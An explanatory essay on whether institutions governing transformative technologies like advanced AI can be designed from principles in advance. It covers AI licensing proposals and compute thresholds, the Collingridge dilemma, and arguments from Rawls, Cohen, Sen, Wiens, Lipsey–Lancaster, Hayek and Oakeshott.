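# Can Institutions for Transformative Technologies Be Designed from Principles in Advance?

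## What it means to specify an institution in advance

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who may decide what, by which procedure, and what happens if someone breaks the rules. Governments have often built the institutions for a new technology while people were already using it, and corrected them in response to accidents and complaints. Some political theorists and AI governance researchers think that a sufficiently powerful technology leaves too little time for this, so they try to work out from principles, before it is widely used, which institutions should govern it. Their critics argue that such institutions can only develop through trial, bargaining and correction.

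Suppose a government wants a body that licenses training, the long computation that gives an AI model its abilities, for very powerful models. Could anyone design that body before such models exist?

Legislators have begun trying to specify an institution for AI in advance. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, a pause in the development of advanced AI, and a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence whose approval developers would need after the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, with Democrats about to take the majority, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*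 (Wilkins, 2026) said the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it.

### Five levels of specification

"Designing" such a body can involve very different amounts of work. The level of specification is how far a design has been worked out, and five levels are worth distinguishing.

| Level | What it settles | Example for the licensing body |
|---|---|---|
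| Aims | What the institution is for | Prevent mass harm from AI models |
| Criteria | The qualities that any acceptable version must have | Independence from the companies it licenses; accountability to the public |
| Decision procedures | Who decides, how, and who may challenge the decision | Commissioners vote on each licence; a refused applicant may appeal to a court |
| Rules | What people must or must not do | No training above the threshold without a licence |
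| Parameters | The numbers inside the rules | The threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations |

The operations in the last row are the elementary calculations a computer performs while training a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ such operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

People who agree on one row of this table can disagree about every row below it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated a draft bill among American lawmakers. Its purpose overlaps with that of Sanders and Casar. A spokesperson quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* said that it would let the federal government block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models. But its procedure is quite different. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington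 block?* reports that the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and that no other department or officer could order a suspension. Under the draft, a suspension requires an imminent threat of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and an outside evaluator who finds such a threat has 72 hours to report it. People who agree on the aim of preventing catastrophe could still disagree about whether a judge or a department should decide, and whether the threshold should be 50 people or 500. Theorists and their critics dispute, among other things, whether some further principle would settle these choices.

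A designer can also settle a level indirectly, by specifying who will decide it later. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar state the aim and define superintelligence as, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They leave the rules and the review process for other advanced models to the new regulator. According to Wilkins, the head of the department would also decide what counts as "advanced" AI, using a threshold that can change as the technology does. This parameter would therefore be set by a decision procedure instead of being fixed in advance.

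*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models (the most capable ones of their day), takes the same approach further down the table. It fixes the sequence of steps before the model exists. The developer consults the regulator, submits a plan for safe and secure training, and begins training once the regulator approves the plan. The regulator writes the requirements for release only while the model is in training, and the developer plans experiments to show that the finished model meets them. A final decision follows when the results are in.

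"Specified in advance" is ambiguous, because a statute can either set a number or create the office that will set it. Creating the office requires much less foresight but more trust in whoever will hold it.

Computing thresholds show why designers are tempted to postpone setting the numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives several advantages of using computing power as a measure. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it, and developers can estimate it before building a model, which matters if they need a licence before training. The report also notes that different types of model use vastly different amounts of computing power, that more efficient algorithms may force very frequent updates to the threshold, and that the measure predicts risk poorly because it ignores how people distribute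 and adopt a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind frontier models doubles about every six months. At that pace, a threshold equal to the largest training run of one year would be a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. This is the problem with a static threshold such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act.

Draft treaties do not agree on a computing threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four name no threshold. The others would ban training from between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range, and would start licensing or monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁵. One published draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), warns readers to treat many of its numbers only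 as guesses and suggests that such details might be left out of the agreement. Its precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose parties left the specifics of inspection to later arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The five levels measure how complete a design is, not whether anyone could carry it out. Koopmanschap and Barten separate an agreement's rules and its institutional structure from the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. A licensing body could have every row of the table filled in and still fail because it had no way to find an unlicensed data centre.

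### Transformative technologies, and what "in advance" can mean

A transformative technology is one that changes the economy or the balance of power enough to alter the conditions existing institutions rely on. In *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*, de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2022) give the late nineteenth century as an example. They argue that telegraphs, railways, and gas and water supplies could not have spread as they did without parallel changes in policy, regulation and culture, and that institutions and technologies continuously adapted to each other. This leaves open whether anyone could have designed the resulting institutions in advance.

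Transformative technologies are defined by their effects, so early designers cannot observe that a technology is transformative and have to act on a prediction that it will be.

"In advance" can also mean before a technology is invented, before it is deployed (released to users), or before it is widely used. The gaps between these stages can be long or very short, and a licence can be required at different points. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) contrasts a licence to deploy a model with a licence to develop one. Deployment licences are closer to the practice in other high-risk activities, but they may come too late, because someone can steal or leak a model before its developer releases it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three possible checkpoints: training, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who has them can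 copy), and access through an API, which lets customers use the model without having a copy. The paper draws on the American agencies that approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, and leaves the "exact hooks" of a licensing regime to future policymakers. Press accounts of the Sanders and Casar bill differ on which stage would need approval. The Los Angeles Times describes federal approval before deployment, while Wilkins describes a permit to work on advanced AI at all.

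A licensing body can be designed well before it acts on a particular model. If a legislature set one up in 2027, it would do so after today's chatbots came into use but before later models did. The more those later models resemble existing ones, the less the body's design counts as made in advance. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) raises the same difficulty about cars. The car of 1908 was clearly a new technology, but it is less clear whether the electric car of 1990 was. Nobody could foresee all the consequences of the electric car, but people could forecast them far better than those of the 1908 car.

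### The Collingridge dilemma

Croy's target was an argument by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, whose book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) contains the standard statement of the problem. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time, which creates a dilemma. While a technology is young, people could change it, but they do not know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

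He used the car as an example. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not predict air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, decades later, both had become very difficult to change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the early ignorance in the dilemma by noting that young technologies are still changing, and that many effects appear only once people have deployed a technology at scale and adjusted their behaviour around it. To explain the later loss of control, Collingridge stressed that technologies come to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many. The same article adds a political cause, which is that constituencies form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

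Collingridge thought that people who decide about a new technology do so under ignorance, without the probabilities that ordinary decision theory requires, and that better forecasting would not solve the problem. They should therefore favour decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. He called this property corrigibility, and equated it with keeping future options open and choosing systems that are easy to control, though he admitted that corrigibility is usually expensive.

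Croy's main objection starts from that expense. To decide how much corrigibility to build in, a developer needs some idea of what monitoring will cost and how bad the errors will be, and Collingridge said nobody can know either early on. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. If the ignorance is complete, Croy argued, it gives no more reason to choose a correctable option than any other. If it is only partial, some prediction is possible and the dilemma is weaker. He thought our ignorance about most technologies is partial, and recommended including some correctable options among those under development, without requiring that every option be correctable. This seems a fair objection to the strict version of the argument, but it does not refute the looser version, that knowledge tends to grow as control shrinks.

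*Social Control of Technological Risks* reaches a similar conclusion from the record of environmental and safety regulation. Industrial democracies have controlled many risks that the strictest reading of the dilemma implies they could not. The tension was milder when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through known pollutants, and more severe when its capabilities were diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. De Andrade and colleagues object to dividing a technology's life into a single early moment and a single late one, because developers make choices throughout, and each choice is a chance to steer the technology.

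For the licensing body, the shortage of early information affects some of the five levels more than others. A legislator can say that future models should not cause mass harm while knowing little about them, but needs to know much more to say how much computing power makes a model dangerous. The effects of laws are also hard to foresee, which de Andrade and colleagues mention but the usual form of the dilemma leaves out. The designer of a licensing body therefore has to predict what the body will do as well as what the models will do.

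The later half of the dilemma is a case of lock-in, where an early choice has become very hard or impossible to undo. Financial commitments can cause lock-in. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, and argues that such commitments strongly discourage any pause. The figures are second-hand, but this is the mechanism Collingridge had in mind. Institutions can also become locked in. Companies that hold licences acquire an interest in the rules that keep others out, and a department with staff and a budget is harder to abolish than a number is to change. A mistaken early design may therefore persist for the same reasons as a mistaken early technology.

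### Three claims about what theory can do

The theory in question is mostly normative theory, which consists of reasoned claims about how things ought to be arranged rather than how they are or will be. A designer needs both normative claims, such as that a licensing body ought to be independent of the companies it licenses, and empirical claims, such as that companies often end up influencing their regulators.

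Following John Rawls, philosophers further divide normative theory into ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory describes a fully just society, usually assuming that people comply with its rules. Non-ideal theory concerns what to do given injustice, non-compliance and bad conditions. The distinction affects even the design of a reporting form. If every developer complied, the licensing body could just ask how much computing power each training run will use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that existing rules rely on self-reported figures. A non-ideal design would have to account for the possibility that some are false. The threshold would belong to what G. A. Cohen called rules of regulation, which people adopt to serve deeper principles, in light of the facts and the rules' expected effects.

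The claim that theory can tell us how to govern a new technology may mean any of three things. The most modest is that theory can establish the aims of a licensing body, and perhaps the criteria it must meet. A more ambitious claim is that theory can determine the body's design, including its procedures and rules and possibly the specific numbers in them. The third is that theory can determine the design while a government is still able to adopt it and the technology can still be changed.

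People often confuse these claims and treat an argument for one as an argument for all. Yet one could consistently hold that philosophers can show what a licensing body is for, but that only experience can show how it should vote. One could also hold that theory could in principle settle the whole design, but only with facts that become available after the technology has spread. The claim about timing can fail for a political reason too, if a sound design is ready but nobody with the power to adopt it wants it. Each claim can hold to different degrees, since a theory might settle an institution's procedures early but never settle its parameters.

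Different evidence bears on each claim. The claim about aims depends mainly on philosophical arguments about whether principles can be justified independently of facts about a particular technology, and whether realists are right that political theory should start from power and conflict rather than moral principles. The claim about design needs evidence that features chosen on principle have the effects their designers expect, which experiments and statistical studies of institutions can test. Proposals for advanced AI show how far down the five levels their designers have got, but a detailed proposal is not yet evidence that it would work. On timing, formal models can identify when acting early beats waiting, and historical cases show whether institutions designed early were adopted and lasted. AI rules written since 2023 are a more direct test, because one can see which provisions legislators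 later changed, and how soon.

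## Whether principles of justice yield institutional designs

### Rawls's four stages

The best-known method for getting from principles to institutions is the four-stage sequence in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Each stage is a point of view from which to answer one kind of question. At each later stage, people learn more facts but are still bound by their earlier decisions.

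The first stage is the original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose principles of justice for their society. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or idea of a good life, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves. They also don't know their society's history or anything about its technology. Rawls argued that they would settle on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity. It also requires governments to make the long-term prospects of the worst-off as good as possible, a requirement he called the difference principle.

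The same people then move to a constitutional convention, where they learn their society's resources, level of economic development and political culture, along with the interests and likely tactics of the people who will live under the constitution. Among the feasible constitutions that protect the basic liberties, they pick the one most likely to produce just and effective laws. At the third stage they act as legislators who know the full range of general economic and social facts, and they mainly apply the second principle. At the last stage judges and officials apply the rules to particular people, and everyone knows all the relevant facts.

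*The four-stage sequence* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) describes Rawls's sequence as the procedure that makes his conception of justice "progressively determinate". The sequence matches the five levels of specification fairly well. For a body that licenses AI, the original position supplies the aims and some of the criteria, the constitutional convention supplies decision procedures such as a right of appeal, and the legislature writes the rules and sets the numbers.

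The case for starting with principles rests on a remark Rawls made about the second stage. He wrote that the problem of designing a constitution would not be "well posed" if the delegates had no independent standard for a good outcome. Likewise, without some idea of what a good decision is, nobody can say which voting rule will lead the licensing body's commissioners to make one.

Rawls also acknowledged that the sequence leaves much open. He thought violations of equal liberty are often obvious, but the justice of economic policy depends on speculative theories, and often the most anyone can say for a law is that it is not clearly unjust. Several constitutions or economic arrangements may pass every test, in which case they are equally just, and any law the legislature enacts within the permitted range by the proper procedure is also just. He didn't regard this as a defect. If he was right,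 principles may not determine whether a federal judge or a new department should have the authority to stop a dangerous model, and a vote would have to settle it.

His largest example concerns ownership. In a property-owning democracy, private citizens own land and capital, and ownership is widely spread. Under liberal socialism, the public owns the means of production, and firms run by workers' councils or appointed managers compete in markets. Rawls thought either system could satisfy both principles. He wrote that which one does so more fully cannot "be determined in advance", because it depends on each country's traditions, institutions and historical circumstances, and he left the choice to political judgment.

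Rawls assumed a property-owning democracy for the sake of illustration and divided its government's economic work into four functions: keeping markets competitive, maintaining employment, guaranteeing a social minimum, and taxing inheritance so that concentrated wealth does not undermine political liberty. His principles justify the inheritance tax but do not set its rate. He said that the theory of justice has nothing specific to offer on how much inequality of wealth is too much for political liberty, and that people must rely on "theory, good sense, and plain hunch".

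Rawls insisted that the four stages are a way of thinking about justice and not a description of how real conventions proceed, so a legislator could work through the first two before a technology exists. But the delegates at the convention rely on general facts about their society, including its level of economic development. A transformative technology changes these facts, so delegates who know only today's facts will choose a constitution for today's society. Rawls let them move back and forth in thought between the constitution and the laws it would produce, but they do so with one set of facts, and the sequence has no further stage for a society whose facts have changed since the convention.

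### Fundamental principles and rules of regulation

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, thought that Rawls had let facts in too early. In "Facts and Principles", an article of 2003 that he later reworked as a chapter of *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, he argued that our most basic principles do not rest on facts at all. By a principle he meant a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. By a fact he meant any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, breaks the argument into three premises:

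1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. That explanation relies on a more ultimate principle, which a person could go on holding even if she came to deny the fact.
3. This cannot continue forever. An endless series would need infinitely many principles, and someone whose convictions rested on one would not clearly grasp what she believed or why.

It follows that behind every principle that depends on facts stands one that does not.

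Suppose a legislator believes that nobody should train a very powerful model without a licence. Her reason is that such models could cause mass harm. That fact matters to her because she believes that people should not expose others to grave danger without safeguards. If powerful models turned out to be harmless, she would drop the licence requirement but keep this second belief. She might support the second belief with a further fact, such as that grave injuries ruin lives. If she keeps explaining why such facts matter, she will eventually state a principle she would hold whatever the facts were.

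Mandle objected that Cohen's idea of justification is too narrow. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust general principles and particular judgments until they fit together, so each can support the other. Our most secure moral judgments also take facts for granted. Cohen admitted that it is bewildering to ask which principles we would affirm for adults whose whole lives lasted 24 hours. The philosophers Tom Hurka and Chris Bertram, replying underneath Mandle's review, said that he had confused what makes a principle true, which was Cohen's question, with how people find out that it is true. Gravity explains why a ball falls, even though people learned about gravity by watching things fall.

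This reply seems right, and it protects Cohen's argument, but it leaves a problem for people designing institutions. If people find their principles partly by reflecting on familiar cases, they will be least sure of those principles when a new technology produces unfamiliar cases.

Lea Ypi (2012) challenges the third premise of Cohen's argument, which he needs to rule out an infinite regress. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, accept that Cohen may be right about the logical structure of principles but deny that this refutes constructivists such as Rawls, who justify principles as the outcome of a suitable procedure. Thomas Pogge points out that "depends on facts" can mean two things: a principle may mention facts, or it may apply only where certain facts hold. For example, the principle "If a model can cause mass harm, its developer must take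 precautions" mentions a fact, but one can accept it before knowing whether any such model exists.

A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Rawls and Cohen agree about what comes next. Cohen distinguished fundamental principles from the rules of regulation that people adopt to serve them. He called such a rule "a device for having certain effects", a phrase he borrowed from Robert Nozick, and allowed that people may also judge those effects by values other than justice. According to Cohen, Rawls mistook the question of which rules to adopt for the question of what justice is.

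Institutions are sets of such rules. The licence, the threshold, the appeal and the licensing body are devices for producing certain effects. If Cohen is right, nobody can derive them from principles alone, because a designer also needs to know what effects they would have.

For a technology that is not yet in wide use, some of these facts don't exist yet, so research today can't uncover them the way it could uncover the composition of a distant planet. How much harm large models will do in ten years, for example, depends on what developers decide to build, who gets access to it, and how companies react to the licensing rules.

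So Cohen's argument supports the modest claim that theory can establish an institution's aims, but counts against the ambitious claim that theory can determine its design. Cohen doesn't seem to have seen this as a problem. Mandle quotes him as saying that the question for political philosophy is "not what we should do but what we ...".

A designer might try to get around the missing facts by writing a conditional rule that specifies what to do for each way the facts could turn out. Rawls proposed a rule of this form for how much each generation should save for its successors. It assigns a rate of saving to each level of economic development, with low rates while people are poor and higher rates as they grow richer. Once just institutions are secure, the rule requires no further net saving. One can accept this rule without knowing which level a society has reached.

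But Rawls could not specify the rates, and he thought the most one could hope for was to exclude certain extremes. He at least had a familiar scale, since everyone has some idea of what it means for a society to be richer or poorer. The obvious scale for AI is computing power, which predicts risk poorly. People writing a conditional rule don't have to predict which facts will hold, but they do have to list the ones that might. With a really new technology, that list may leave out the case that occurs.

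David Wiens, in *An Internal Problem for Ideal Theory*, also raises the possibility that a new technology could put the principles themselves in doubt. Using the theories of Rawls and Nozick, he argues that the content of a normative principle depends on what the theorist assumes about the world, such as how scarce resources are, how easily people can act together and what motivates political leaders. Cohen could answer that such principles are not ultimate. That seems fair, but designers seldom work with ultimate principles. They work with claims such as "a regulator should be independent of the companies it licenses". This claim assumes that the companies' interests conflict with the public's and that the regulator can understand the technology without the companies' help.

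### Whether reform needs an ideal to aim at

Even if theory can't produce a design, it might help reformers choose a direction. Rawls gave this role to ideal theory, and left the question of how to get closer to the ideal to non-ideal theory. A. John Simmons defended this division in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010), arguing that nobody can properly judge a reform without a long-term target.

The licensing body illustrates why. Suppose a legislature could make oversight much easier next year by licensing only two companies. This might be an improvement by itself, but if the legislature also wants control over AI to be widely shared in the long run, it may be a step backwards, and the two licence holders would fight to keep the arrangement. A legislator who compared only next year with this year would miss the problem.

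Amartya Sen denied that reformers need an ideal of this sort. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he claimed that a theory of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing the options people actually have. It isn't necessary because people can rank two options without knowing the best one. They can see that a regulator that checks the figures companies report is better than one that takes them on trust, even if they have no picture of the perfect regulator. It isn't sufficient because people can know the best option without knowing how to rank the others. A legislator who knows that the perfect regulator would be both independent and quick still may not know whether to prefer an independent regulator that takes two years over each licence or a quick one whose staff come from the industry.

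Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, takes a position between these two. She argues that a society needs an ideal to make sustained progress, though not for every improvement. Because people can't agree on a complete ideal, she thinks they should work out an incomplete one together and use it as a guide. She also warns against treating the ideal as instructions for what to do now, since putting Rawls's two principles into effect immediately might be disastrous. Some of what justice requires has nothing to do with getting closer to the ideal, as when punishing a criminal is right even if the publicity of the trial inspires copycats.

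Sen seems right about single comparisons, and Simmons and Berg seem right about long sequences of reforms in which early steps are hard to reverse. Transformative technologies often involve such sequences, which makes a target more valuable but no easier to find. Gerald Gaus has argued that reformers know least about the social arrangements furthest from their own. The kind of ideal David Estlund defends, which people will predictably fail to meet, may be a sound standard without being a useful plan. Berg's incomplete ideal is probably the most a designer can use. For the licensing body, it might contain two or three commitments, such as that no company should be able to decide on its own to impose a catastrophic risk, and that the public should be able to remove whoever makes that decision instead.

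### Diagnosing failures before they happen

In *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory*, Wiens proposes that designers start from what has gone wrong rather than from an ideal target. He models this approach on engineering, where an architect decides what values a building should embody and an engineer works out whether it will stand up. Wiens argues that political philosophers have done the architect's part of institutional design and neglected the engineer's.

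Wiens illustrates this with the philosopher Allen Buchanan's proposal that international law recognise a new state only if it protects its citizens' basic human rights, respects the rights of people in other states, has not usurped a legitimate state, and is minimally democratic. Wiens asks who would enforce this rule, without disputing the values behind it. States that abuse human rights would gain nothing by agreeing to it, and many states that respect rights at home depend on oil and other resources from governments that don't. Buchanan had a principled design but did not explain why states would comply, and anyone who wants an international licensing agreement for AI faces the same question.

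Wiens's alternative, institutional failure analysis, has three steps. The designer identifies a failure, diagnoses it, and then designs something that will avoid it.

Wiens treats a failure as an injustice that some feasible alternative would remedy, and argues that people can recognise one without an ideal by comparing real cases. People dissatisfied with American health care could rank the systems of Canada, Sweden, Nigeria and several other countries, and then debate their reasons for the ranking. Some would stress health outcomes and others equal access. They may never agree on how to weigh the two, but they can agree that better outcomes in Nigeria, or wider access in the United States, would be an improvement.

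The diagnosis is partly moral and partly causal. Wiens illustrates the moral part with John Stuart Mill's criticism of Victorian marriage. Mill described what the law did to wives, who had no property of their own and no legal rights over their children, and compared their position with slavery, which his readers already condemned. He didn't need a theory of the perfect marriage to do this. The causal part is to identify the mechanism that produces the bad outcome. Finding a correlation is not enough, because a reform that leaves the mechanism alone will at best relieve the symptoms.

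Finally, the designer treats each proposal as a hypothesis and looks for ways it could fail. For example, opportunists might exploit the new institution, or it might prevent later improvements.

Wiens did not write about new technologies, but his method could still apply to one that has not yet failed. The process can begin with an arrangement that creates an undue risk of a bad outcome, so designers don't have to wait for an accident. They may consider hypothetical alternatives, as long as these are feasible. In the search for future failures, which Wiens calls "counterfactually retrospective," designers imagine having adopted the proposal, look back at how it would have gone wrong, and change it.

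The first step therefore still holds, and so does much of the moral diagnosis. Someone could follow Mill and compare a company deciding alone whether to release a dangerous model with one deciding alone whether to start up a nuclear reactor, which most countries don't allow.

The causal diagnosis is much harder. Wiens calls it an entirely empirical task, and his examples all have a record to study: bridges that collapsed, marriage laws that had been in force for generations, national health systems with published statistics. For an untried technology, the designer has to guess at the mechanism. Guessing can produce any number of possible failures, but it gives little basis for deciding which ones most need guarding against. Evidence from older technologies helps only if it concerns the same kind of outcome. Wiens criticises philosophers for ignoring this, citing an argument about the duty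 to help poor individuals that relied on studies of the growth of whole economies. A legislator who justified AI licences by pointing to the safety record of licensed aircraft could be making a similar mistake.

But a licensing body can fail because of the technology it licenses or for reasons common to regulators. People have run regulators long enough to know how they go wrong. Companies misreport their figures, officials hope for jobs in the industry they oversee, and decisions come too late. A designer can guard against these problems before the first powerful model exists by requiring independent checks, limiting officials' later employment in the industry and setting deadlines. Failure analysis can therefore help a good deal with an institution's procedures and some of its rules, but it can help little with setting a danger threshold for models nobody has built, except where those models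 resemble ones already in use.

Wiens is also closer to Cohen than his title suggests. He rejects principles that theorists derive for an idealised society in which everyone complies, but he keeps the underlying values, such as society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens, and expects designers to appeal to them throughout. He allows that ideal theory may help start the process by making people dissatisfied with what they have. The dispute is about whether a designer could work out something between the values and the facts early on and rely on it later. Wiens thinks not, and his main reason comes from economics.

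### The theory of the second best

In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions required for the best possible outcome in an economy can't be met, it is no longer generally best to meet the others. Moving closer to the ideal in one respect can therefore make things worse overall.

For example, suppose that when a factory's product sells at price *P*, buyers want a quantity *Q* = 100 − *P*, so that *P* = 100 − *Q*. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes pollution that costs the neighbours 40. The market has two faults. A single company controls it, and that company doesn't pay for the pollution.

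The unit that brings output to *Q* is worth 100 − *Q* to its buyer and costs society 60, counting the pollution. The gain from it is 40 − *Q*, so the best output is 40. Adding up the gains gives a total surplus of 40*Q* − *Q*²/2, which is 800 at that output.

A monopolist ignores the pollution and chooses the most profitable output. Each extra unit it sells lowers the price of all the others, so the extra revenue from that unit is 100 − 2*Q*. This equals the company's own cost of 20 at 40 units, so it produces 40. The company makes too little because it is a monopoly and too much because it doesn't pay for pollution, and these two effects cancel out exactly.

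If a government that believes in competition breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about the pollution, competing firms expand until the price falls to 20, at 80 units. The surplus is then 40 × 80 − 80²/2 = 0, because buyers gain 3,200 and the neighbours lose 3,200. If the government instead leaves the monopoly in place and charges it 40 per unit for its pollution, output falls to 20 units and the surplus to 600.

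| Market | Polluters pay? | Output | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | No | 40 | 800 |
| Competition | No | 80 | 0 |
| Monopoly | Yes | 20 | 600 |
| Competition | Yes | 40 | 800 |

The total returns to 800 only if the government corrects both faults. This equals the total under the uncorrected monopoly, but 1,600 that used to be the monopolist's profit now goes to the public as pollution charges. Someone who accepts Rawls's difference principle might therefore have a strong reason to prefer one arrangement to the other, even though someone who cares only about the total would not. Principles still matter here, but for judging the whole arrangement rather than each part separately.

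Rawls accepted something close to this. In practice, he wrote, people usually have to choose between unjust arrangements, and the best available one may contain "an adjustment of compensating injustices". Wiens applies the point to ideal theory as a whole. A principle that is right for a society in which everyone complies may not be right, or even helpful, in one where some people don't.

Partial reforms can still help. In the example, the result depends on how harmful the pollution is. If each unit does *c* of damage, the surplus is 2,400 − 40*c* under monopoly and 3,200 − 80*c* under competition, so breaking up the monopoly raises the surplus whenever *c* is below 20. With damage of 10 per unit, the surplus rises from 2,000 to 2,400.

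A legislator would face a similar calculation in deciding whether to break up a dominant AI developer while developers still don't pay for the harm their models do. She could be sure that concentrated power is bad and that companies should pay for the damage they cause, and still not know whether a breakup alone would help. That would depend on the size of the harm, the kind of fact Collingridge thought people learn only after a technology has spread.

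## What designers can know before a technology is in use

A designer may lack facts other than the size of a harm, and facts can be missing for different reasons. She can try to ask people if thousands of them each know a small part of what she needs, but not if nobody has discovered it yet.

### Knowledge that many people hold in pieces

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He granted that if one mind knew every person's wants and every available resource, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. But this information is scattered among many people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict one another, so no single mind has all of it.

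Hayek argued that much of the knowledge planners need is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. It also can't reach a central office as statistics, because compiling statistics lumps together things whose differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave these decisions to the "man on the spot".

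That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and learns it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce. Hayek stressed that nobody designed this system, and that people stumbled upon it and learned to use it before they understood it.

A body that licenses AI models would have the same difficulty. Its scientists might know more than anyone else about how a model's abilities grow with computing power, but they wouldn't know that nurses at one hospital have stopped checking a model's advice on doses, or that an engineer at one company no longer trusts a safety test. An application form collects only the facts its author thought to ask about, and an author who writes it before the models exist will miss many of them.

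Hayek's own text limits this argument. He admitted that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and he said the dispute was about who should plan, not whether anyone should. Whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus is largely a scientific question, so experts may be best placed to answer it.

Prices also carry information only about things people pay for. In the example of the polluting factory, the neighbours lose 40 on every unit, but the price doesn't reflect that loss. When a technology harms people who neither buy nor sell it, its price won't reflect what they know about the harm, so some other institution has to gather that information.

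Governments have even designed institutions that use Hayek's mechanism. In 1990 the US Congress limited sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let their owners trade permits, so that owners who could cut emissions cheaply would do so and sell their spare permits to others. Congress didn't need to know what a cut would cost at each plant, but it did need to know that sulphur dioxide causes acid rain, a link scientists had been studying for about twenty years.

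Hayek's argument therefore counts more against writing detailed rules in advance than against deciding early who must report what to whom. Even without knowing what the nurses will notice, a designer can set up a way for them to report it.

### Skill that written rules leave out

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought Hayek was himself too fond of doctrine. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education quotes Oakeshott's remark that Hayek's plan to resist all planning "belongs to the same style of politics" as the plans it opposed.

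Oakeshott called this style rationalism. In his essay "Rationalism in Politics" (1947) he argued that every skilled activity involves two kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge is whatever people can put into rules, like the instructions in a cookery book. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and people acquire it by working alongside someone who has it. According to a review of Oakeshott's work in Partisan Review (1957), the rationalist denies that practical knowledge exists. A rationalist treats the cookery book as the source of cooking, although somebody had to know how to cook before anyone could write it.

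FEE also gives a reason why no such book could be complete. People have to interpret a rule to apply it. A second rule about how to interpret the first would also need interpreting, and so on without end.

A statute might tell the licensing body to refuse any model that poses an "unreasonable risk", and the body might publish guidance on what counts as unreasonable. An examiner would then have to decide whether the guidance covers a model that passed every test but behaved oddly in one trial. At some point she would have to use her judgment. Oakeshott thought judgment comes only with practice, and nobody has practice in licensing a technology that doesn't exist yet.

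But the same regress affects old rules, and legal systems cope with it by appointing judges, whose interpretations stand unless a higher court overturns them. A designer can do the same for a new technology by specifying who interprets the rules, how those interpreters are trained and who hears appeals. She can also recruit people with related skills, such as reactor inspectors and the engineers who already test models, though they would still have a lot to learn.

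Oakeshott's alternative to rationalism is harder to apply to something new. In *Romanticism in Politics*, Falck quotes Oakeshott's comparison of politics to seamanship, which uses "the resources of a traditional manner of behaviour" to keep the ship afloat. Oakeshott thought reformers should follow up what a society's arrangements already imply. For example, he argued that by the time women won the vote, the law already treated them as full citizens in most other respects, so excluding them had become inconsistent.

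Existing arrangements may offer conflicting precedents for governing a transformative technology. Governments license nuclear reactors, but most democracies don't license books, and an AI model resembles both in some ways. A legislator who wants to follow tradition still has to choose which one, and she would probably need a principle to do so.

### Discoveries that nobody has made

Better reporting and experienced staff would ease the problems that Hayek and Oakeshott described. They wouldn't supply knowledge that nobody has yet.

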